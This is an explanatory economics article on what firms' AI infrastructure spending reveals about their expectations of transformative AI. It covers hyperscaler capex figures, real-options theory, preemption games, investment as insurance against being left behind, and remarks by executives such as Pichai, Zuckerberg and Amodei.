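# What Firms' Investment Reveals About Expectations of Transformative AI

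## What can a firm's spending say about the AI it expects?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree about when, or whether, it will arrive, but companies have to make investment decisions before anyone knows. Ordering a data centre today, or deciding not to, is a bet on demand several years from now. Some economists therefore treat corporate investment as evidence of what managers expect. This evidence is hard to interpret because a firm may hold back even though it expects radical change, or spend heavily on an outcome it thinks unlikely.

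### Basic terms

Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026. According to the company's own breakdown, quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A server bought in 2026 has to earn back its price by about 2032, so we can learn something from the purchase about what Alphabet expects over those six years, but hardly anything about what it expects in the 2040s.

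Research and development (R&D) is spending to create new knowledge and products. In AI, it includes researchers' salaries and the computing time used for experiments and training runs. When a company rents chips to train a model, it records the rent as an R&D expense, and the chips' owner records their purchase as capex.

An investment is irreversible if the firm cannot recover most of its cost after changing its mind. The foundations and grid connection of a data centre in rural Texas are an example. The cost of chips looks easier to recover while chips are scarce. Kovar (2026), in *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*, reports that the cloud company Oracle renewed or resold expiring contracts for its AI chips at a 20% premium in the quarter to August 2026, during a shortage. But an owner would most want to sell chips after a collapse in demand, when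 other owners would be selling too.

Net present value is the value today of a project's expected future income, less its cost. If the project costs C now, brings in R₁, R₂ and so on in later years, and the firm discounts future income at a yearly rate r, then

NPV = −C + R₁/(1+r) + R₂/(1+r)² + …

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and earns income for five years, and the discount rate is 10%. If the firm expects income of $3 billion a year, the net present value is about $1.4 billion and it should build. A modest drop in expected demand that cut this income to $2.5 billion a year would lower the value to about minus $0.5 billion, and the firm should not build.

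Revealed preference means inferring what someone believes or wants from what they choose. For example, a person who carries an umbrella under a clear sky probably expects rain. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) apply this idea to spending on AI infrastructure. They assume that firms keep investing until the last project has a net present value of zero, and infer from the observed spending that firms expect AI-sector productivity to rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 in the near term.

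For a single project, the method usually gives a lower limit on the probability that managers assign to an outcome. Suppose the $10 billion data centre would earn $6 billion a year if AI demand is strong and $1.5 billion if it is weak, so that it breaks even when the chance of strong demand is about 25%. An outsider who knows these payoffs and sees the firm build can infer that the managers put the chance above 25%, but not whether they put it at 30% or 90%. An outsider who doesn't know the payoffs learns even less, because a larger payoff from strong demand would justify building at a lower probability.

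### Four kinds of firm

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the most capable models and spend much of their money on computing power. Computing power and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *AI scaling*, a collection of data and analysis from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Developers can test unreleased models, so they have private evidence about what is coming. They also have to raise money, which gives them a reason to sound confident.

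Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, are companies that run very large cloud data centres. They own most of the assets in the AI build-out and rent much of the capacity to others, including AI developers.

Suppliers sell chips, servers and power equipment to the firms that build AI data centers. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that Dell, which builds servers, had $16.4 billion of AI server revenue in the three months to July 2026 and a backlog of $95 billion at the end of that period. A backlog that large gives Dell good reason to expand, whatever its managers expect from AI. A supplier's investment reveals more about its expectations when the investment will pay off only after current orders have run out, as with a new chip factory.

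The largest group is firms that may use AI or lose their business to it, such as banks, publishers and law firms. Many are incumbents, meaning they were already established in a market when a new technology arrived. They seldom build data centres, so their expectations are more likely to show in their software budgets, their hiring and the projects they drop. If AI transforms the economy, most of the change has to happen in firms like these.

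Some companies fall into several groups. Alphabet trains models, rents out computing power and sells its own AI chips. It is also an incumbent in web search, where revenue growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes investors' fear that AI is taking business away from search. An outsider cannot tell how much of Alphabet's capex is meant to earn new income and how much to protect existing income.

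### How much the firms are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. The figures in the table vary in quality. Filed figures come from annual reports to the US securities regulator, guidance is a company's own public forecast, and estimates come from outsiders.

| Period | Firms | Capex | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
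| 2022 | Five US firms | $155bn | Filed |
| 2023 | Five US firms | $150bn | Filed |
| 2024 | Five US firms | $226bn | Filed |
| 2025 | Five US firms | $381bn | Filed |
| 2026 | Amazon | about $220bn | Guidance, October 2026 |
| 2026 | Alphabet | $195–205bn | Guidance, October 2026 |
| 2026 | Microsoft | about $170bn | Guidance, October 2026 |
| 2026 | Meta | $135–145bn | Guidance, October 2026 |
| June 2026 to May 2027 | Oracle | about $70bn, net | Guidance, June 2026 |
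| 2026 | Nine firms | $957bn | TrendForce forecast |
| 2027 | Five US firms | $1,090bn | Estimate by Wachter and Wachter |
| 2027 | Nine firms | over $1,500bn | TrendForce forecast |

Wachter and Wachter compiled the filed totals. The October guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta adds up to $720–740 billion. In January, Fitzgerald put the same total at a little over $640 billion. Oracle's chief financial officer expected net capital spending of $70 billion in fiscal 2027, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *甲骨文CFO：预计2027财年资本净支出为700亿美元，投资回报具备充分保障*. That figure leaves out a further $20–25 billion of customer prepayments and timing differences. Oracle kept its guidance unchanged in September, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026).

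The companies have so far given no dollar figures for their 2027 spending, so every figure for that year comes from outsiders. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The October 14, 2026 forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, covers Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together with the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Analysts at Visible Alpha expect $1.2 trillion of technology infrastructure spending in 2027 (cited in Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The estimates differ partly because they cover different firms.

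The rows are not fully comparable either. Microsoft's filed figure for 2025 covers the twelve months to June 2025, whereas its guidance for 2026 covers the calendar year, which starts eighteen months after the earlier period did, so comparing the two exaggerates yearly growth. The totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud services. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. On the other hand, the five-firm totals omit Elon Musk's xAI and four smaller data-centre owners, whose spending Wachter and Wachter put at about $38 billion in 2025. None of this changes the general pattern, which is that spending was flat in 2022 and 2023 and has since grown several times over.

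### From evidence to observed spending

A manager sees evidence about AI, forms a belief, and makes a decision that leads to spending that appears in the firm's accounts. Outsiders see only the spending, and each step can fail to follow from the one before it.

Managers' expectations depend on the evidence they look at, which is often customer orders. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet attributed the spending in its first guidance for 2026 to customer demand and "the growing opportunities ahead of us". Amazon told analysts in October that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years. These expectations are enormous, but they concern sales of computing power, and a very successful ordinary technology could meet them. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and found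 none from either company. This is weak evidence, because executives on such calls talk mostly about the next few quarters. Managers' incentives can also bias their expectations, and those who have staked their careers on AI may read ambiguous evidence hopefully.

A firm's spending depends on more than its beliefs about AI. A firm that expects great change but does not know which chips or products will win may gain by deciding later, which economists call the option value of waiting. Its low spending then understates what it expects. Spending can also overstate expectations, because a firm may build early to keep a competitor from taking the customers first (preemption), even without much confidence in the technology. Managers' own interests can also raise spending, since a chief executive whose pay or standing rises with the size of the company may approve a project that shareholders with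 the same beliefs would refuse.

Contracts complicate the inference further, because a firm may be building on the strength of a customer's expectations about AI rather than its own. Oracle's chief financial officer said that signed long-term customer contracts support all of the company's capital investment. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of capacity built on Amazon's chips. If OpenAI signs a contract because it expects transformative AI, and Amazon builds because it has the contract, the two firms' spending is not independent evidence of that expectation. Amazon still makes its own judgement, at least about whether the customer will be able to pay.

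A firm's recorded spending can also differ from what it decided to spend for reasons unrelated to AI. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending figure from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because other companies had delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said on the same call that demand still exceeded supply. The cut did not reflect a loss of confidence, though an outsider might have read it that way.

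Spending also depends on financing, so two firms with the same belief will spend different amounts if one can borrow cheaply and the other cannot. Oracle has smaller cash reserves and a lower credit rating than its big competitors, and it owed $125 billion at the end of August. It spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 and planned to raise another $40 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). Even larger firms have less cash to spare. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which is the cash left over from their operations after capex, fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. When a company gives up most of its free cash flow to invest, its spending is better evidence of its beliefs than a speech, because it is committing money to them.

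A remaining difficulty is that reported capex measures only part of what a firm has put at risk. Meta will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and then lease the buildings from their joint owners. Its capex guidance includes principal payments on finance leases (Meta 2026, second-quarter results), while Amazon and Alphabet exclude such payments from theirs. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, eighteen times its capex for the quarter. At Oracle, some customers bring their own hardware, and the company signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts in one quarter without needing extra capital of its own. Kovar reports that when asked about lower capital spending at Oracle, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts that the necessary capital "doesn't all have to flow from the Oracle side".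 Oracle's capex could therefore fall even as the capacity it runs increases.

### Spending as evidence and as cause

Spending can reveal what managers expect of AI, but it can also affect when advanced AI arrives. Epoch AI finds that training AI systems with more computing power, electricity and data has consistently produced better performance, so buying computing power can bring advanced AI forward whatever the buyer's reasons. A hyperscaler that builds only because it fears a rival reveals little about its own expectations, but its chips can still contribute to that progress. A publisher that closes a division because it expects AI to replace the product reveals a strong belief but adds no computing power.

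As evidence of belief, spending is best measured by the money a firm stands to lose. Its effect on AI progress is best measured in computing power, and dollars can be a poor guide to that. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027 and shipments by almost 36%, which implies about 40% more revenue per server. Some of that increase pays for more powerful machines, and some is inflation. TrendForce attributes part of its higher spending forecast to component shortages, more expensive equipment and advance payments to suppliers. Epoch AI measures computing power more directly and finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

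How much chip spending advances AI research also depends on who uses the chips and for what. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Google, Meta and other companies that train large models owned much of the rest, but a good deal of it ran existing products. Capex that serves current customers advances research only indirectly, through the revenue it brings in.

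A forecaster who treats a firm's spending both as evidence of what its managers expect and as a cause of AI progress can easily count the same money twice. Many forecasts of AI progress start from the growth of computing power, which already includes the effect of this spending. The spending should then move the forecast further only if the managers know something the forecaster does not, such as the results of an unreleased model. The managers' track record is also hard to judge, because if a company expects powerful AI, spends hundreds of billions of dollars on it and turns out to be right, the spending helped make the prediction come true.

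## When does it pay to invest, wait or run a trial?

Under the net present value rule, a firm invests whenever a project is worth more than it costs. Pindyck argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) that this rule is wrong if the firm cannot recover its money and could invest later instead. Such a firm holds a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make, expand, delay or abandon an investment. When the firm invests, it gives up the option to delay, so it should count the value of that option as part of the project's cost. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) is the standard textbook on the subject.

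### A project with two possible outcomes

Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 60 in a year, with equal probability, and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year. The expected value of 120 is worth 109.1 today, so investing now has a net present value of 9.1. The firm could instead wait a year and pay the 100 only if the project turns out to be worth 180. Waiting gives the firm a 50% chance of gaining 80, which is worth 36.4 today. The difference of 27.3 is the option value of waiting.

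About 18.2 of this gain comes from avoiding the bad outcome, in which the firm would have paid 100 for something worth 60. The other 9.1 comes from paying the 100 a year later. Postponing payment appears to cost nothing because the example leaves out the income the project would earn in its first year. If that income came to more than about 30 by the end of the year, on top of the values of 180 and 60, the firm should invest at once. The example also assumes that the cost stays the same, that the opportunity remains open, and that all uncertainty disappears within the year. A firm that waits a year to see how good AI becomes will know more, but it will still be guessing about later years.

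Pindyck's example includes the income a firm loses by waiting. A factory costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be permanently either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building now has a net present value of $300. A firm that waits a year loses this year's $100 but can build only if the price rises, which increases the net present value to $386. Building now would be the better choice only if the factory cost less than $642.

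### The investment threshold

In most industries, information arrives continuously. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, therefore consider a firm that can invest at any time in a project whose value, V, keeps changing. V grows by an average of μ a year, and its volatility, σ, measures how widely yearly percentage changes vary around that average. To invest, the firm pays a one-time cost, C, that it cannot recover. McDonald and Siegel assume that the opportunity never expires and that past changes in V do not help predict future ones.

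The firm's best plan is to choose some level H and invest when V first reaches it. On that day it gains H − C. The value of the plan today is

(H − C) × (V/H)^β

The second factor is the value today of one dollar that the firm will receive when V reaches H. This factor shrinks as H rises, because the firm will probably have to wait longer and may never get there. The exponent β is the positive root of

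½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0

where r is the discount rate. The first two terms add up to the average growth rate of V^β, and the equation sets this rate equal to r, which is the return that investors require for waiting. A higher H gives the firm a bigger gain, but later. Setting the derivative with respect to H to zero gives the best compromise:

V* = β/(β − 1) × C

V* is the investment threshold, the project value at which investing now becomes better than waiting. If r is greater than μ, then β is greater than 1 and the threshold is higher than the cost. The table applies the rule with a discount rate of 10%. Its last column gives the first-year income that would bring the project's value to the threshold, assuming that income grows at the rate μ forever.

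| Growth μ | Volatility σ | β | Threshold as a multiple of cost | First-year income needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 2.11 | 1.9 | 14.2% of cost |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.51 | 2.9 | 22.1% of cost |
| 5% | 20% | 1.61 | 2.6 | 13.2% of cost |

With growth of 2.5%, the firm should build a $10 billion data centre only once it would be worth about $19 billion, or $29 billion if its value were twice as volatile. Such multiples are common in this theory. If the value has no expected growth and its variance, σ², equals the interest rate, McDonald and Siegel's threshold is exactly twice the cost. The published version of their article, McDonald and Siegel (1986), also allows for risk-averse investors and again finds that, for reasonable parameters, a firm should wait until benefits are twice the costs.

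Faster expected growth raises the multiple, because the firm has more to gain by deciding later, but it also makes the project more valuable today. In the table, doubling growth from 2.5% to 5% slightly lowers the income at which the firm invests, whereas doubling volatility raises it by more than half. A manager who becomes more optimistic about demand for AI should therefore build a little sooner, and one who becomes less certain about it should build much later.

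Waiting also costs a firm the income that the project would have earned, which Pindyck treats as a yearly percentage of the project's value (7.5% in the first row of the table). As this percentage becomes very large, the option to wait loses its value and the ordinary net present value rule applies again. The firm may also lose the opportunity, for instance to a rival. McDonald and Siegel show that a yearly chance of losing it has the same effect on the threshold as an equal increase in the discount rate. A 10% chance would lower the multiple in the first row from 1.9 to about 1.5.

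These multiples are only illustrations for AI projects, because there is no long record for estimating the projects' volatility and their value may jump when a developer releases a new model. The theory also assumes that a firm learns by watching, but Pindyck points out in separate work on projects of uncertain cost that a firm can resolve some uncertainty only by investing.

### Why bad news matters more than good news

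Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives a simpler rule. A firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected loss from investing too soon, which is the probability that next period's news will reveal the investment as a mistake multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. Possible good news does not enter this comparison. Bernanke named this the "bad news principle" in a 1983 article.

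In the two-outcome project, if the good outcome rises from 180 to 280, the value of investing now rises from 9.1 to 54.5 and the value of waiting rises from 36.4 to 81.8. Both gain the same amount, so waiting is still better by 27.3. If the bad outcome instead falls from 60 to 30, the advantage of waiting grows to 40.9. Maoz (2004) explains why in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. A firm that invests now and a firm that waits for good news will both own the project once the good news arrives, so they collect the same profits from then on. Their results differ only before the good news arrives, or if it never does.

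If a manager comes to believe that the best case for AI is far better than previously thought, but the bad case and its probability stay the same, the manager has no new reason to hurry. Higher volatility makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and it raises the investment threshold because only the bad ones affect the timing. Bernanke notes that a firm can be right to go ahead with a project that has a small positive present value while postponing one with an enormous present value.

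Maoz applies the principle to regulation. Suppose a government caps prices at a level that they would reach only after the project had passed its investment threshold. The cap makes the project less valuable but does not change when the firm should invest. By the same reasoning, outsiders can learn little from a firm's timing about how large a boom its managers expect beyond the point where they would invest anyway.

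A firm that is sure change is coming can also hold back because it doesn't know which investment to make. Bernanke describes an economy that imports energy from a newly formed cartel, where firms must choose between energy-intensive and energy-saving equipment. Either kind may look better than leaving the money idle, but the right choice depends on whether the cartel survives, and investment can collapse until firms find out.

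However, waiting makes sense only if the firm expects useful news fairly soon. Bernanke points out that uncertainty has no effect on the investment decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. A manager who thinks nobody will know before 2040 whether AI will be transformative has almost no reason to wait until 2028 for the answer. The manager might still have reason to wait for news about next year's models or customers.

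### Waiting for a better version

A buyer of AI has a further reason to wait, because next year's system may be better than the one on sale today. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made this argument about new technology in general in a 1976 essay, reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983). A firm that expects a better machine soon may have good reason not to buy a useful one now, since it would quickly become obsolete. Its refusal can look irrational to someone who assumes that technology will not improve. David, in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, concludes that a policy to speed up innovation can delay the adoption of its results.

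Later economists turned Rosenberg's argument into formal models. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) surveys many of them. In a 1984 model by Balcer and Lippman, the announcement of a new discovery can lead firms to put off buying technology that is already available. *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption* (Weiss 1994) tested Rosenberg's argument on firms' adoption decisions and found support for it.

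Firms can take a long time to adopt even a technology that turns out to be very profitable. Hoppe's example is the basic oxygen furnace, a steel-making breakthrough from 1949. The first major American producer to adopt it did so only in 1964, yet by 1980 the furnace accounted for 80% of US steel capacity. The economist Ulrich Doraszelski has suggested that steel firms may have been waiting for the technology to mature. The dates alone don't show whether he is right, because managers who doubted the furnace would also have delayed adopting it.

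Firms may also wait so that they can learn from others. In a model by Mariotti that Hoppe describes, the first adopter reveals to everyone how good the technology is, so each firm would like another to go first. In several of the models in Hoppe's survey, a firm can pay for its own experiment instead of waiting for others.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a trial and waiting for a firm deciding whether to use AI. The model has two dates. The best available AI has quality m₀ today and will have an unknown quality M at the later date, which Tewari expects to be higher on average. A firm with organisational capability k, such as usable data and trained staff, earns A × k × m in each period from AI of quality m, where A is the importance of the task. Full deployment costs C, which the firm cannot recover. The factor δ converts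 income at the later date into today's money.

If the firm deploys now, its expected payoff is

D = A k₀ m₀ − C + δ A (k₀ + d) [m₀ + ρ(E[M] − m₀)]

The firm pays the cost and immediately earns income from today's AI. By the later date, running the system has raised its capability from k₀ to k₀ + d. The term ρ is the share of future progress that the installed system captures without another round of spending. It is low for a company that has built its procedures around how one model behaves, and high for a company that can easily replace the model.

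If the firm waits, it pays nothing today and deploys later only if that is profitable:

W = δ E[max(A k₀ M − C, 0)]

A pilot costs p and earns no income today, but it raises the firm's capability by ℓ before the same later decision:

P = −p + δ E[max(A (k₀ + ℓ) M − C, 0)]

Greater uncertainty about M doesn't change the value of deploying now if the average stays the same, because D depends only on the average. But it tends to raise the value of waiting and of piloting, because the firm can still decide not to deploy if progress is disappointing.

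Faster progress is more complicated because it makes all three choices more attractive. Suppose M rises by the same small amount in every possible outcome. The payoff from deploying now rises in proportion to ρ(k₀ + d), because the installed system captures only part of the improvement. The payoff from a pilot rises in proportion to k₀ + ℓ, multiplied by the probability that the firm will deploy afterwards. Faster progress therefore favours piloting over immediate deployment when

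(k₀ + ℓ) × Pr(deploying after the pilot) > ρ (k₀ + d)

The condition for waiting is the same, but with ℓ set to zero. It is easiest to meet when an installed system would capture little of the progress and the firm will probably want to deploy later.

Tewari illustrates the model with invented values, setting the quality of today's AI at 1 and the cost of full deployment at 2. Two of the cases follow.

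| Expected future quality | Share of progress captured | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When the expected quality is 1.8, immediate deployment loses money and the firm should run a pilot. With these values, faster progress favours the pilot because the chance of deploying afterwards is about 57%, above the 17% needed. When the expected quality rises to 2.4, immediate deployment becomes profitable, so a firm following the net present value rule would deploy. But the pilot is worth far more, and a firm that expected faster progress would have even better reason not to deploy yet.

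Immediate deployment can be the best choice if the installed system captures enough of future progress. At an expected quality of 1.8, deploying a system that captures 80% of that progress is worth 0.358, more than either alternative. By Tewari's formula, the minimum share needed to make immediate deployment the best choice is about 66% at an expected quality of 1.4, 48% at 1.8 and 73% at 2.4. Moderate progress can thus bring deployment forward, while very rapid progress delays it. Tewari presents this pattern as a result of the chosen numbers, not as a general law.

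The case for piloting also depends on a generous assumption about how much a pilot teaches the firm. In Tewari's example, a pilot adds 0.4 to the firm's capability and full deployment adds only 0.2, although Tewari acknowledges that full deployment may teach a firm more. If the pilot also added 0.2, its value in the first row would fall to about −0.045, and the firm should wait.

The main model also leaves out competitors. In an extension, Tewari subtracts a fixed cost of delay from the value of waiting and piloting, which makes early deployment more attractive, but competitors still do not respond to each other. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI and business software, and may hold investments that the paper's subject affects. That is a reason to treat the practical advice, though not the algebra, with some care, especially since the numbers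 are not estimates from real firms.

High expectations of AI can also lead firms to invest sooner. Liu's *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty* models a firm whose available AI performs well with some fixed probability, with no better version on the way. As that probability rises, the firm adopts AI at a lower level of market demand, and therefore sooner. The two models are consistent because confidence that today's AI works leads firms to spend sooner, while expecting much better AI next year may lead them to wait.

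The same distinction applies within a data centre. Chips do not improve after purchase, so the prospect of better ones is a reason to delay buying. A building can house several generations of chips if it has enough power and cooling, so its owner benefits much more from later improvements in chips. A hyperscaler that expects chips to improve rapidly could reasonably construct the building early and wait to buy most of the chips.

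### What low spending can tell an observer

Pindyck's widget factory illustrates how much the option to wait matters for revealed preference. Suppose an outsider knows all the payoffs but not the probability that managers assign to the high price. The factory has a positive net present value whenever that probability is above 20%, but waiting is better than building now at any probability up to 88%. Managers may therefore think the high price is very likely and still not build, in which case an outsider who relies on the net present value rule will wrongly conclude that they put the probability below 20%.

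The option to wait makes a decision to build more informative. If the firm builds, the outsider can infer a probability above 88%, as long as the managers were free to wait and had no rival to worry about.

Low spending on AI is therefore compatible with high expectations of it, particularly when managers expect to learn a lot soon or think current systems will quickly become obsolete. But it is not evidence of high expectations, since managers who expect nothing from AI will also spend little. Spending on pilots may help distinguish these two groups of managers. In Tewari's example, the most a firm should pay for a pilot rises from about 0.22 to 0.69 when the expected quality of future AI rises from 1.8 to 2.4. A company that keeps paying for serious trials, and designs them so that the lessons will carry over to later models, probably expects those models to be worth having. Most trials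 are cheap, though, so even a modest expectation of progress would justify them.

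## Why would a firm spend heavily on something it thinks unlikely?

High spending can be as misleading as low spending about what a firm expects. A firm may build early to take an opportunity before a rival does (preemption), or because lacking AI would do it too much harm in the unlikely event that AI transforms the economy. Its managers may also have personal reasons to copy other firms.

### Investing before a rival does

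Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, model preemption between firms that choose when to adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper every year, which is a reason to wait. But competition makes the technology less valuable to the second firm to adopt, so that firm waits for the cost to fall further, and the first adopter earns a monopoly profit in the meantime.

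Steg (2015), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, plots a numerical example of the two-firm model that shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose adoption costs 100 today and about 8% less each year, a lone adopter earns 3 a year, two adopters earn 1.2 each, and the discount rate is 2%. A firm certain of going first would adopt after about 15 years, when the cost had fallen to 30, and its rival would follow more than 11 years later. In today's money, going first would be worth 35.8 and going second only 28.3. The rival would therefore rather adopt just before year 15, the first firm would respond by moving earlier still, and so on. This stops at about year seven, when adoption still costs 56 and going first or second is worth the same 28.3. Competing to go first therefore eliminates the leader's advantage without making the follower better off.

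The firms have the same expectations about the technology whether the first of them adopts it in year seven or year 15. An outsider who saw the earlier date and ignored the rivalry would think the managers were far more optimistic than they are.

Rivalry does not always cause a race. Fudenberg and Tirole show that both firms may adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. In Steg's second set of numbers, where each firm earns 0.6 a year before anyone adopts and a lone adopter earns only 2.2, both firms can do best by waiting until about year 35. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, finds that two firms competing in research may also both hold back for longer than a single firm would.

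When future demand is uncertain, competition also reduces the option value of waiting. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, finds that competition "drastically erodes" this value, so firms invest when net present value is barely above zero. In Grenadier's model, firms cannot react to each other's investments. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, show that once a firm can invest sooner to take a rival's growth opportunities, there is an equilibrium in which waiting has no value and every firm follows the simple net present value rule.

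When a rival might take an opportunity first, a firm's decision to invest is weaker evidence that it expects success. In Pindyck's widget example, the probability of a high price needed to justify building falls from 88% to 20% if a rival would certainly take the opportunity next year.

For the project with two possible outcomes, investing now was worth 9.1 and waiting was worth 36.4. If a rival has probability q of taking the whole opportunity during the year, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 36.4. Investing now is therefore better than waiting if q exceeds 75%.

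That is a high threshold, and it rises if the rival would take only part of the opportunity. If the firm kept a quarter of the value of waiting after the rival arrived, waiting would be at least as good as investing now, however likely the rival was to arrive. A rival can take all of a scarce site with a grid connection, but it is unlikely to take every cloud customer. The calculation also treats the rival's arrival as random. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a synthesis of this research, points out that this approach does not explain why competitors enter. A real rival may be making the same calculation, and then each firm's fear of the other can be enough to start the race.

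### Spending as insurance

Competition can make a firm give up waiting, but it does not by itself justify a project that the firm expects to lose money. A firm may still want such a project if the alternative is to be left behind. Suppose a firm wastes C by building if transformative AI does not arrive, and loses L by not building if it does. If p is the probability that it arrives, the expected waste from building is (1 − p) × C and the expected loss from not building is p × L. The firm should build when the second is larger, which means when

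p > C/(C + L)

With C = $200 billion and L = $2 trillion, the minimum probability is about 9%. Managers could think transformative AI is very unlikely and still approve the spending, much as a homeowner insures a house without expecting a fire. These figures are illustrative. C is close to Alphabet's capital spending for 2026, but nobody knows L, the cost of being left behind, and the minimum probability depends heavily on it.

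| Loss from being left behind (L) | Minimum probability if C is $200bn |
|---|---|
| $200bn | 50% |
| $500bn | 29% |
| $1tn | 17% |
| $2tn | 9% |
| $10tn | 2% |

The condition can also be written as p/(1 − p) × L > C, meaning that the odds of transformative AI multiplied by the stakes must exceed the potential waste. An outsider who sees a firm risk $200 billion learns that this product is above $200 billion, but not how much of it comes from the odds. The managers may think transformative AI is as likely as not and expect moderate losses from missing it, or they may think it is very unlikely but expect that missing it would ruin them.

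Growth in spending is ambiguous for the same reason. If a firm doubles C to $400 billion and L stays at $2 trillion, the minimum probability rises from 9% to 17%. But if the managers now expect the winners to take twice as much of the market, L doubles too, and the minimum stays at 9%.

The formula assumes that building always prevents the loss, but a firm may build the data centres and still have an inferior model. If building works only half the time, the minimum probability doubles to 18%. The protection also ends when the servers need replacing, so chips bought in 2026 would not protect a firm that expects transformative AI in 2045. The relevant probability is therefore that transformative AI arrives before the servers need replacing.

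How much a firm builds can reveal more than its decision to build at all. Suppose the first $150 billion already prevents most of the $2 trillion loss, and another $50 billion would prevent only $100 billion more. Spending the extra $50 billion makes sense only if p is above 33%. To infer p this way, an outsider would need to know how quickly the protection from additional spending diminishes, and the firms themselves probably don't know that.

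### What executives have said

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, made the insurance argument in July 2024 on the company's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). A Barclays analyst asked whether the industry might be overbuilt by the following year and what return the spending would earn. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" for Alphabet. He added that surplus infrastructure would last a long time and that the company could use it elsewhere in the business.

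If Alphabet could recover half the cost of unneeded capacity by using it for search or YouTube, C in the example would fall to $100 billion and the minimum probability to about 5%. However, ordinary products can absorb a small surplus more easily than a large one, and Alphabet was spending $13 billion a quarter at the time, about one-fourth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026.

Pichai gave no probability, and by "risk" he could have meant either the size of a loss or its size multiplied by its probability. If he meant size alone, he was saying only that L is much larger than C. If he meant size multiplied by probability, he was saying that p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C. That is the condition for investing, so it adds little to the fact that Alphabet was investing.

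In a podcast interview in September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. He gave the example of a company that plans for superintelligence in five years, when it is possible in three, and is left "out of position". He was therefore worried about being late as well as about missing the technology altogether. Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, and Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, transcribe his remarks slightly differently but with the same meaning.

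In the same interview, he called an AI bubble "quite possible". *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, published in the interviewer's newsletter, Sources, quotes his account of railroads and internet fibre, in which companies borrowed too much, demand faltered for a while and many went out of business. He noted that the survivors could then buy distressed assets, which is an argument for keeping some money back.

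Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta's survival does not depend on AI. Anthropic's position is different. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2026 interview that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could arrive in one to two years (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Yet he would not buy as much computing power as that belief might seem to justify, because the revenue could take several more years to follow. A company that bought enough for a breakthrough in 2027 would go bankrupt if it came in 2028.

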